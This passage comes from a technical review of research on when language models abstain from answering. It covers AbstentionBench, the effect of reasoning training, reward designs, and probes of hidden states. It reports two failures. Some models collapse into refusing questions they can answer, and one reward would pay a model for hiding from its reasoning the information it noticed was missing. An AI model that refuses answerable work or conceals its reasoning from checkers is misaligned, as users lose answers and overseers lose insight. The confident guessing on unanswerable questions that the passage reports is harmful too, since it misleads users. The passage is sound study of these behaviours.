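| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning, built on Qwen2.5 32B Instruct) | 0.80 | 0.43 |
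| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning, built on Llama 3.3) | 0.81 | 0.46 |

Model size made almost no difference. The largest Llama 3.1 Instruct model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its recall was only two points higher. Models did well on questions whose answers nobody knows and much worse on most other kinds. Some had a recall near zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details.

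The instruction-tuned Llama models abstained more than their base models, by 22 points at 8B and 15 at 70B. Some of this gain probably comes from learning to reply to questions at all, since accuracy rose even more. Still, the result counts against the idea that all tuning after pretraining makes models less willing to abstain.

The two reasoning models had much lower recall than the instruction-tuned models they were built on. Recall fell from 0.71 to 0.43 in s1.1 and from 0.66 to 0.46 in R1 Distill. These drops average 24 percentage points, which the paper reports as 24%. The relative drops are 39% and 30%. Recall also fell on the mathematics and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training targets most.

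For s1.1, lower abstention could be a trade-off for higher accuracy, since accuracy rose on the mathematics and science datasets as recall fell. But R1 Distill had much lower recall than Llama 3.3 on two of the mathematics datasets without being more accurate. Llama 3.3 already solved over 97% of the answerable problems in both, and R1 Distill solved slightly fewer. Across all the models, accuracy and recall rose together on one set of grade-school problems but moved in opposite directions on questions about recent events.

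Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the reward used in reasoning training favours definite, confident answers. But s1.1 and R1 Distill learned by imitating reasoning traces, so a reward could have affected them only through the models that wrote those traces. A simpler explanation is that if nearly every trace ends with a solution, a model trained on them will learn to end its own reasoning that way. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, had a recall of 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69. The two models may differ in many other ways, but a reward for reasoning evidently doesn't have to produce recall as low as s1.1's.

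The test procedure may also have contributed to the drop. The researchers let the reasoning models think for up to 4,000 tokens, then made them answer. They inserted "Final Answer:" before s1.1's reply and used a similar cue with R1 Distill, but the instruction-tuned models had no such cue. Such cues encourage a definite answer, and nobody has measured how much of the 24-point drop they explain.

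### Longer reasoning

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps by interrupting s1.1 after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose with the token budget, but abstention recall stayed flat on one grade-school dataset and fell on another. R1 Distill showed a similar trade-off on the science questions and the harder mathematics. On the easier mathematics, it often stopped before 512 tokens, so a larger budget made little difference.

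These results are weaker evidence than they look. A model that has to answer in the middle of a calculation may express uncertainty because it hasn't finished, and that would count as abstention on an unanswerable question. The experiment with o1 avoids this problem because it used OpenAI's own setting for reasoning effort, and there the results were mixed:

| Reasoning effort | GPQA (science) | GSM8K (grade-school maths) | MMLU (harder maths) |
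|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Recall hardly changed on mathematics. On science it rose and then fell, which doesn't fit a steady effect in either direction.

Results for newer models also conflict. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) used 6,069 image-instruction pairs to test models that plan a robot's actions. In the GPT-5.4 family, higher reasoning effort lowered the rate of abstention, while model size had little effect. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix software bugs that didn't exist. The model correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, but the margin of error was about 7 points. Changing the prompt had a larger effect than changing the reasoning effort.

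Prompts also affect abstention on AbstentionBench. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification if a question was underspecified or rested on a false assumption. This raised recall in both reasoning and non-reasoning models with little loss of precision. They doubt that it addresses what they see as an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. But if an instruction can make a model abstain on more of the right questions, at least some of its earlier failures came from a tendency to answer rather than an inability to detect the problem.

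### The stages of Tülu 3

The comparison of s1.1 and R1 Distill with their starting models says little about reinforcement learning. For that, the benchmark's best evidence is its test of Tülu 3, the family built on Llama 3.1, after each stage of training:

| Stage | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
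| DPO | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| RLVR | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

DPO raised recall by 10 points at both model sizes. SFT raised it by 8 points in the larger model but left the average unchanged in the smaller 8B model. There, recall improved for most reasons to abstain but dropped sharply on questions with missing context, which make up 12 of the benchmark's 30 subsets. Later training stages didn't make up this loss. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such questions.

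RLVR lowered recall by two points in the smaller model and one in the larger. These drops fit the theory that right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing, but they are much smaller than the 24-point drop in the two imitation-trained models, and random variation in the models' replies could account for much of them. This RLVR stage also raised accuracy by at most a point, so it may have been too mild to show what heavier reinforcement learning does. Controlled training runs provide a stronger test of the theory.

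Tülu's gains from SFT and DPO may come partly from training on questions similar to the benchmark's. Its training data included the training portion of CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with, and seven of the benchmark's subsets come from CoCoNot's test questions. None of the seven concerns missing context, the one category in which Tülu got worse. Llama 3.1's Instruct models offer a partial check on this explanation. They also improved on their base models overall, and missing context was again among their weaker areas.

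In these models, abstention improved while token probabilities became less reliable. DPO more than doubled the confident errors that Huang and colleagues counted in Tülu 3 8B, yet it also raised the model's abstention recall. The two studies used different questions, but together they show that preference tuning can make a model more certain of the answers it gives and also more willing to point out a false premise or an unknowable answer.

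### The judge and the focus on recall

All these figures depend on the small Llama model that judged whether each reply was an abstention. Its 88% accuracy was measured on about 150 replies, so the margin of error is roughly five points either way. Larger judges were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. When GPT-4o labeled a reply an abstention, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 86% for the small judge. But it found only 77% of the true abstentions, while the small judge found 83%.

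The hand-labelled replies came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B answering general questions. Nobody checked the judge on reasoning models or on mathematics, where the main result matters most. However, a bare reply such as "6√2" is easy to classify, so misjudgements are unlikely to explain drops of 20 points or more.

The judge's prompt could also bias the scores, because it includes the benchmark's own label for whether the question calls for abstention, with a warning that the label may be wrong. A judge that relied on the label would tend to count a vague reply as an abstention if the question was unanswerable and as an answer if it was answerable, which would inflate both recall and precision. This would affect every model, so it casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparisons between models.

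Kirichenko and colleagues justify their focus on recall by reporting that precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets. A later test by the UK's AI Security Institute casts doubt on this. The institute rebuilt the benchmark and ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a subset of 2,104 questions. Recall was 0.657, almost exactly as in the paper, but precision was only 0.542. If about 45% of the questions were unanswerable, the model must also have abstained on about 45% of the answerable ones, which makes its recall much less impressive.

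Recall alone also doesn't show whether a model has become worse at recognising unanswerable questions or less willing to abstain on any question. Suppose a model abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and 20 of 100 answerable ones, and training halves both numbers. Recall falls from 0.60 to 0.30, but precision stays at 0.75. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, falls from 0.67 to 0.43. Kirichenko and colleagues report that F1 also fell in the reasoning models, but that could happen, as in this example, without any loss of precision. Telling the two cases apart requires the rate of abstention on answerable questions before and after training.

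### Newer models on the same questions

The models in the original study date from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that a newer reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, had a recall of 0.53 on AbstentionBench, meaning that it failed to abstain on nearly half of the unanswerable questions. Its predecessor, o3, had a recall of 0.44. OpenAI had trained the newer model on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including requests with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The improvement is consistent with this training, though the two models also differ in other ways.

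*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer systems on six of the benchmark's datasets. The table shows recall for three of these datasets, alongside the Institute's results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Reason to abstain | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 91% | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Missing information in a maths problem | 57% | 62% | 68% | 62% |
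| False premise | 50% | 56% | 59% | 67% |

The newer models are far more capable than the small Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, but they did only slightly better on mathematics problems with missing information. The percentages imply that each dataset had between 23 and 54 unanswerable questions. On the mathematics problems, Claude beat the small Llama by three questions and GPT-5.2 beat it by six. Whenever the newer models abstained on these problems, they were right to, so they weren't hedging indiscriminately. Current methods can handle the task, since versions of Qwen3-8B that Pan and colleagues trained to abstain recognised between 93% and 98% of the problems with missing information.

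Results on questions about recent events are harder to interpret. Recall was 73% for Claude, 36% for GPT-5.2 and 20% for Gemini, and Pan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's low score to overconfidence. But the benchmark counts these questions as unanswerable because their answers changed after the tested models were trained. By default, it compares answers from October and December 2024. A model trained on later text could give the correct new answer and still be marked as failing to abstain, so anyone testing a newer model has to update the dates first.

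### Reasoning models compared with people

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to six pairs of instruction-tuned and reasoning models from the Qwen3, Olmo, Falcon, Phi and Llama families. The study used 500 test questions each from AbstentionBench and QuestBench. QuestBench's unanswerable questions are grade-school math problems with one necessary quantity removed. The prompt stated that information might be missing and instructed the model to stop reasoning and abstain as soon as it detected that this was the case.

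Even with this warning, every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering. The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining, largely because of four of the six. The gap between the two skills was 1.67 larger on the log-odds scale in the reasoning models, a factor of about 5.3 in the odds.

A larger gap between accuracy on answerable questions and abstention on unanswerable ones can't alone support Tsvilodub and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning training makes abstention worse. The gap also grows if the model only gets better at the answerable questions, and reasoning training is meant to improve answers. Suppose an instruction-tuned model answers 63% of the answerable questions correctly and abstains on 63% of the unanswerable ones. If a reasoning model scores 80% and 43%, the gap is larger because abstention got worse as well as because answers improved. If it scores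 90% and 63%, the gap is larger even though abstention hasn't changed.

They also recruited 126 people and analysed the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person saw six questions, half of them unanswerable, and pressed a button to say whether a definitive answer was possible. They then typed the answer or explained what was missing. People recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, though less reliably than answerable ones, and spent about as long on each kind. All the reasoning models abstained less accurately than the people. The comparison favours the people somewhat, because they had seen worked examples and had to make an explicit choice on every question, whereas the models could start solving the problem without making that choice.

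Tsvilodub and colleagues used another language model to find the first sentence in each reasoning trace that mentioned missing information. On unanswerable questions, that sentence appeared within about the first quarter of the trace. The models then kept reasoning, and their traces were at least as long as those for answerable questions. The same happened in the ladder problem, where s1.1 pointed out the missing length and then spent most of its reasoning trying to guess it. Many of these failures therefore can't be due to overlooking the missing information. However, mentioning missing information isn't the same as judging the question unanswerable, and whether a model's internal activations contain that judgement is a separate question.

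### A reward for stopping

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four reasoning models with GRPO and a reward meant to make them stop once they had noticed the gap. If the reasoning has n sentences and sentence k is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n,

where a is 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model mentions the missing quantity in sentence 10. If it reasons for 40 sentences and then abstains, the reward is 0.625. If it abstains after 12 sentences, the reward is 0.917. If it reasons for 40 sentences and makes up an answer, the reward is 0.125.

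When the reasoning never mentions missing information, the last term is zero, so a made-up answer gets 0.5. A correct abstention always earns more than 0.5, but a model that is going to guess scores higher if it doesn't mention what is missing. This could make its reasoning less informative to someone checking it.

About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. The researchers compared their reward with two simpler ones, which also counted a correct abstention as a success. One rewarded only correctness, and the other also penalised length. The table shows results on AbstentionBench for the models with about 4 billion parameters:

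| Training | Recall, subjective and false-premise questions | Recall, other questions | Accuracy, subjective and false-premise questions | Accuracy, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Correctness only | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Correctness and length penalty | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Reward for stopping | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The reward for stopping raised recall without lowering accuracy, and it shortened reasoning by 44% across all four models. The correctness reward raised recall considerably more but lowered accuracy somewhat. On the grade-school mathematics problems, the correctness reward was slightly better on average than the reward for stopping, both at abstaining (0.71 against 0.69) and at answering (0.76 against 0.73). The improvement in abstention therefore doesn't depend on penalising unnecessary reasoning. The main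 benefits of that penalty are shorter reasoning and, on AbstentionBench, a smaller loss of accuracy.

The claim that the training preserves accuracy is less well supported on mathematics. The three smaller models answered 92% to 95% of the grade-school problems correctly partway through training with the reward for stopping, but 72% to 76% by the end. This drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's reported average loss of three points over both benchmarks. In a separate test, the trained Qwen model wrongly abstained on 18.4% of answerable questions, compared with 33.3% for a method that stops the model when its internal activations suggest a question is unanswerable.

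The training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so the models may have learned to recognise these particular kinds of gap. The correctness-only run still offers evidence about the cause of the problem, because it made models abstain more while using the same algorithm as much reasoning training and the same right-or-wrong form of reward. It differed from ordinary RLVR in that many of its questions had no answer and the grader accepted abstention as the right response to them.

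## Training experiments on abstention

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems normally uses only questions that have answers, and it gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer. Several groups have changed one of these conditions while keeping the same algorithm to test whether reinforcement learning itself stops a model from abstaining.

### Unanswerable problems in the training data

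In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. But every problem was answerable and only correct answers earned a reward, so the models were never rewarded for replying "I don't know".

They tested the models before and after training on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 mathematics word problems (UMWP), 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens are located (SelfAware), and 246 problems of their own. Abstention fell in all four models on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% after. Only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box counted as abstaining, so a response that pointed out the missing information and then gave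 a conditional answer would not have counted.

Shi and colleagues made their own unanswerable problems by having OpenAI's o3-mini edit ordinary ones. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 + 7/17. The erased number is 7. o3-mini removed the words "starting with 1", which makes 37 also possible, because the integers could run from 27 to 44. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. In other problems, o3-mini made a condition vague, added an impossible one, asked about something the problem never mentions, or deleted the question. Two of the researchers checked 300 edited problems and judged 87% sound, so the training probably also rewarded some abstentions on problems that were still solvable.

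Shi and colleagues then replaced 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which the model was rewarded only if it said "I don't know". The table compares ordinary training with training on the 10% mixture.

| Model | Abstention, UMWP: ordinary | 10% | Abstention, SelfAware: ordinary | 10% | Accuracy, GSM8K: ordinary | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 90% | 88% |
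| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 80% | 80% |

Three of the models learned to abstain on most of the unanswerable problems, far more often than before any reinforcement learning, so the training did more than preserve their earlier willingness to abstain. The smallest model needed a 30% mixture.

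Accuracy mostly fell by between zero and five percentage points. It fell by as much as ten on AMC23, a competition with 40 problems, but that was in the smallest model, which had hardly learned to abstain, so abstention can't explain the drop. Accuracy fell further with a larger share of unanswerable problems in training. When the share was 50%, Llama's average accuracy on the answerable tests fell from about 36% to 25%.

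Shi and colleagues used only the unanswerable questions from SelfAware, and all their answerable tests were mathematical. The SelfAware results suggest that abstention learned on mathematics carries over to factual questions, but a score of 99% doesn't show that the model can tell answerable factual questions from unanswerable ones.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) measured both kinds of error. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT and then GRPO. About 30% of the reinforcement learning questions were unanswerable. On those questions, the model earned a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On answerable questions, it earned 1 for a right answer and lost 1 for abstaining.

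| Training | Accuracy, answerable | Abstention, answerable | Abstention, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| None, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| No penalty for abstaining on answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |

Training only on answerable questions nearly eliminated abstention. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data raised abstention on such questions to 68.1%, but accuracy on answerable ones was ten points lower than it could have been. Before training, the model abstained twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones, so it seems to have used "I don't know" mainly for questions it found hard. Five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, produced most of the improvement without any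 training, so the model could evidently already recognise many unanswerable questions.

### Rewards for abstaining when knowledge is missing

In both of these experiments, declining an answerable question scored no better than getting it wrong. A three-way reward separates the two, for example by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, whether or not the question has an answer.

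*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a group of two responses, one that abstains and one that is wrong. If both score −1, neither has an advantage, so the pair gives GRPO no training signal. With the three-way reward, the abstention scores 0 and the wrong answer −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention's relative score is +1 and the wrong answer's is −1, and training makes abstention more likely.

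Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents. If the reward for abstaining is a, answering has a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2, which the table lists as the threshold.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
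| −1 (same as an error) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Changing only the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 raised abstention from almost zero to 24%. Errors fell by 20.1 percentage points and correct answers by only 3.7, so most of the additional abstentions replaced errors. Averaged over CRAG and three other question sets the model hadn't trained on, errors fell by 28.9 points and correct answers by 7.8.

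The three-way reward also didn't make the model abstain too much on grade-school mathematics, where it declined 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right. A model trained by SFT to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed in 256 attempts declined 91.3% of the mathematics problems. It may have declined so many partly because it could no longer solve them, since ordinary SFT on the same factual questions had lowered mathematics accuracy from 83.0% to 16.3%.

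Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the abstention reward for two smaller models on multiple-choice medical questions with an added "I don't know" option:

| Reward for abstaining | Granite 2B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen3 4B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
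| −0.5 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

At a reward of 0.3, Qwen made far fewer errors, while Granite stopped answering. Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without severely harming accuracy, but the results look less favourable when compared with the models before training. At a reward of 0, Qwen made as many errors as before training, and its share of right answers was ten points lower. At 0.3, its shares of right and wrong answers both fell by about 17 points. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

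Pan and colleagues tried to adapt the reward to the difficulty of each question. If a share p of the model's attempts in a group are right, they add 1 − 2p to the relative score of each abstention. With one right answer in five attempts, abstentions gain 0.6, and with four in five they lose 0.6. This strengthens the incentive to abstain when p is below 50% and to answer when it is above, but it leaves the threshold at 50%, although Pan and colleagues present it as an alternative to a fixed 50% threshold. By their own derivation, answering is worth 2p − 1 and abstaining 1 − 2p, which are equal at p = 0.5. In their single run, the adjustment improved the abstention F1 score on only 17 of 31 datasets.

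### Abstentions that never occur

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model produces. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained on 0.03% of questions before training, even though the prompt invited it to. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an abstention. After training with a reward of −0.25, the model never abstained, and it got 66% of questions right and 34% wrong.

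Jha and colleagues addressed this by first using SFT on data in which a random 30% of the answers had been replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They describe this as halving the errors while lowering accuracy by about ten points, relative to the untrained model. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the SFT stage removed eight points of errors and 31 points of right answers, so training on random abstentions evidently doesn't teach a model when to abstain.

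### Collapse into constant abstention

The opposite failure, in which a model stops answering altogether, is the subject of *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a model answers a question with probability s, and answering scores m on average while abstaining scores zero. The gradient on the log-odds of answering is then

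s(1 − s)m.

The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in 1,000 attempts. Training therefore does almost nothing to make a model that has nearly stopped answering start again, even on questions it can answer correctly. The usual KL penalty contains the same factor, so its effect also weakens.

Because a model uses the same parameters for every question, training it to abstain where m is negative can also make it abstain where m is positive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5 and abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer when it is at least 82% likely to be right. On half the questions it is right 90% of the time and averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 points. On the other half it is right 20% of the time and averages 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4. A general shift toward abstaining raises the overall average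 from about −1.5 toward zero, so the score rises during training even though the model also stops answering questions it knows.

With GRPO, the signal can disappear completely. If all eight responses in a group abstain, every reward is 0, and so is every relative score. If the model answers once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of its groups contain only abstentions. Some training methods discard such groups and sample again. Che and colleagues prove that resampling doesn't change the expected signal per sampled response, because the model must write many more responses to find the rare answers.

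Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem. Suppose seven responses abstain and one is wrong, with a penalty of λ. The mean reward is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so after normalization the wrong answer gets −2.65 and each abstention gets +0.38, for any λ. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. In groups with at most one answer, any penalty therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50%.

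Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The model's first token decided whether it answered or refused. On 500 questions that it could answer reliably, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions in the training mixture, the median stayed at 1.000, so training on the hard questions had made the model refuse the easy ones. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

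The researchers deliberately chose a training mixture on which answering every question lost points. They suggest that Wei and colleagues avoided collapse because their penalty was only 1 and their data may have been easier. This explanation fits the runs with retrieved documents, where Llama started with more right answers than wrong ones. Without documents, however, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong on CRAG and still answered about a third of the questions after training, so a negative starting score is not enough to cause a collapse.

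### Three ways to prevent collapse

Che and colleagues' remedy is to remove the option of abstaining during training. The model answers every question and gives a confidence score, and its reward combines correctness with a Brier score, much as in Damani and colleagues' experiments. Abstention happens only after training, when software withholds answers below a chosen confidence threshold. They give correctness a weight above 1 so that the model always gains by being right more often. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions above the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They read confidence from the model's internal activations with a small added layer, so they haven't shown that the remedy works for confidence stated in words.

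*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* keeps abstention as an option and changes the objective. Its three-way reward is 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error, so the threshold for attempting the task is a success probability of c. In a maze task, training with RLOO worked only for a narrow range of c. At c = 0.1 the agent stopped using the fallback, and at 0.3 or above it always used it. A language model trained on mathematics at c = 0.4 also learned to always abstain.

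The proposed objective is

(1 − c) log P(right) + c log(1 − P(wrong)).

The gradient of log P(right) is the gradient of P(right) divided by P(right), so the update toward right answers doesn't shrink as they become rare. But the method still has to sample a right answer to learn from one. In the maze at c = 0.8, it collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts per update but not with 64.

This objective also has a slightly different optimum from the three-way reward. If the model is right with probability q when it answers, it should answer with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q), capped at 1. As before, it should always answer when q is at least c. But when c = 0.8 and q = 0.2, it should still answer a quarter of the time, whereas under the three-way reward it should never answer.

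The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with five instructions, ranging from "always attempt an answer" (c = 0) to "avoid guessing" (c = 0.8). On AIME competition problems, the most cautious instruction lowered the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and the success rate by only 3.1 points. On AbstentionBench, the F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for the developer's instruction-tuned model of the same size. However, 0.677 is only modestly higher than the F1 of about 0.62 that a model would get by abstaining on all the pooled questions.

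A user may want to choose the threshold directly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) puts a target p in the prompt and sets the penalty for a wrong answer at p/(1 − p), which makes p the threshold. An earlier attempt with GRPO had produced a model that ignored the target. He, He and colleagues found that most groups contained only one or two different rewards. The model learns nothing from a group in which all the rewards are the same, and when there are two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size, as in the example with seven abstentions.

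They therefore left out the division. Since the penalty reaches 9 at a target of 90%, they also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets during training. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they restored the division, the model again abstained equally often at every target.

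### Whether reinforcement learning causes the loss

Reinforcement learning does not by itself make a model stop abstaining. Wei and colleagues used the same algorithm and questions with two different rewards, and abstention almost disappeared under one and tripled under the other. Shi and colleagues, and separately Liang and colleagues, also increased abstention by adding unanswerable questions and rewarding the model for declining them. The loss of abstention in ordinary training therefore depends on using a reward that never favours abstaining and questions that all have answers.

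Even when a three-way reward expresses exactly the right preference, the training algorithm can produce a model that never abstains or never answers. Dividing by the standard deviation can also erase the penalty meant to set the threshold. A model can abstain more without becoming better calibrated. Wei and colleagues found that their training further increased the model's already high confidence in its outputs, although fewer of its confident answers were wrong.

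Lower accuracy after abstention training could mean that the model has lost ability or that it is withholding answers it could have given. To separate the two, He and colleagues set the target to zero, which tells the model to answer everything. Accuracy was then 57.4%, compared with 58.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a larger model, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%. In their experiment, at least, learning to abstain reduced ability very little. Liang and colleagues ran no such test, so their model's ten-point drop in accuracy could have either cause.

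Users still lose out when a model withholds right answers, and how much they lose depends on how well the model can tell what it knows. On SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, He and colleagues' smaller model missed its accuracy targets by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for the model with ordinary training. This implies the smaller model was right on only about 8% of the questions it chose to answer, hardly better than the 5% it got right when it had to answer them all.

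## Whether uncertainty remains inside the tuned model

A model that answers an unanswerable question may not have detected that it is unanswerable, or may have detected this and answered anyway. Developers have to restore the model's information about its uncertainty if training destroys it, but a prompt, a different reward or outside software might be enough if the model only stops acting on it. At least some of this information survives training, since adjusting the temperature corrected most of the miscalibration in Anthropic's 2022 model, and reasoning models often mention missing information before giving a definite answer. Researchers have looked for the rest in models' activations.

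### What a linear probe can show

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. In Qwen2.5-7B the list has 3,584 numbers. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that takes one such list, h, and computes a probability

p = σ(w · h + b),

where σ is the function from the DPO loss. The term w · h multiplies each number in the list by its own weight and adds up the results. To build a probe for unanswerable questions, researchers run the model on questions with known labels, record the hidden states, and adjust w and b until p is high for the unanswerable questions and low for the others. They leave the language model itself unchanged and test the probe on new questions.

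A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information that separates the two kinds of question. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, because the probe learned to find it from the researchers' labels, and the information may not affect the model's later layers. One way to test this is to erase the information from the hidden states and check whether the model behaves differently.

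A probe can also succeed by picking up differences in wording. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) avoided this by using pairs of statements that differ only in the decisive words. One pair has Bruce Darnell serving in the United States Army (true) and in the United States Marine Corps (false).

If a probe finds the right answer when the model answers wrongly, that does not prove that the model's output lacks the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample in which a model always scores option A at 0, and scores option B at −1 when B is right and −2 when B is wrong. The model always chooses A, but anyone who sees the score for B can tell which option is right.

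### Unanswerable questions in hidden states

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) applied probes to three instruction-tuned models. Each question came with a passage that didn't always contain the answer. They trained the probes on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions per dataset, using the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the reply. The table shows F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions with one of the models, Flan-UL2. The last row is the score for calling every question unanswerable, calculated from the size of each test set.

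| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's replies, ordinary prompt | 46.3% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Model's replies, prompt that mentions unanswerable questions | 92.3% | 83.9% | 67.3% |
| Probe, ordinary prompt | 90.4% | 87.3% | 78.3% |
| Always "unanswerable" | 66.7% | 81.6% | 57.4% |

The probe identified unanswerable questions far better than the model's own replies did, although on Natural Questions it was only slightly better than calling every question unanswerable. Mentioning unanswerable questions in the prompt brought the replies close to the probe's performance on two of the datasets. The model could therefore act on much of the information the probe detected once the prompt allowed it to abstain.

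Slobodkin and colleagues also erased the direction in the first token's hidden state that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. On SQuAD, the F1 score of Flan-UL2's replies fell from 50.1% to 31.2%, which suggests that the model had been using the information, though too weakly. The erasure also lowered exact-match accuracy on answerable questions from 87.1% to 82.0%, so it wasn't perfectly selective.

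### Reasoning models that fail to abstain

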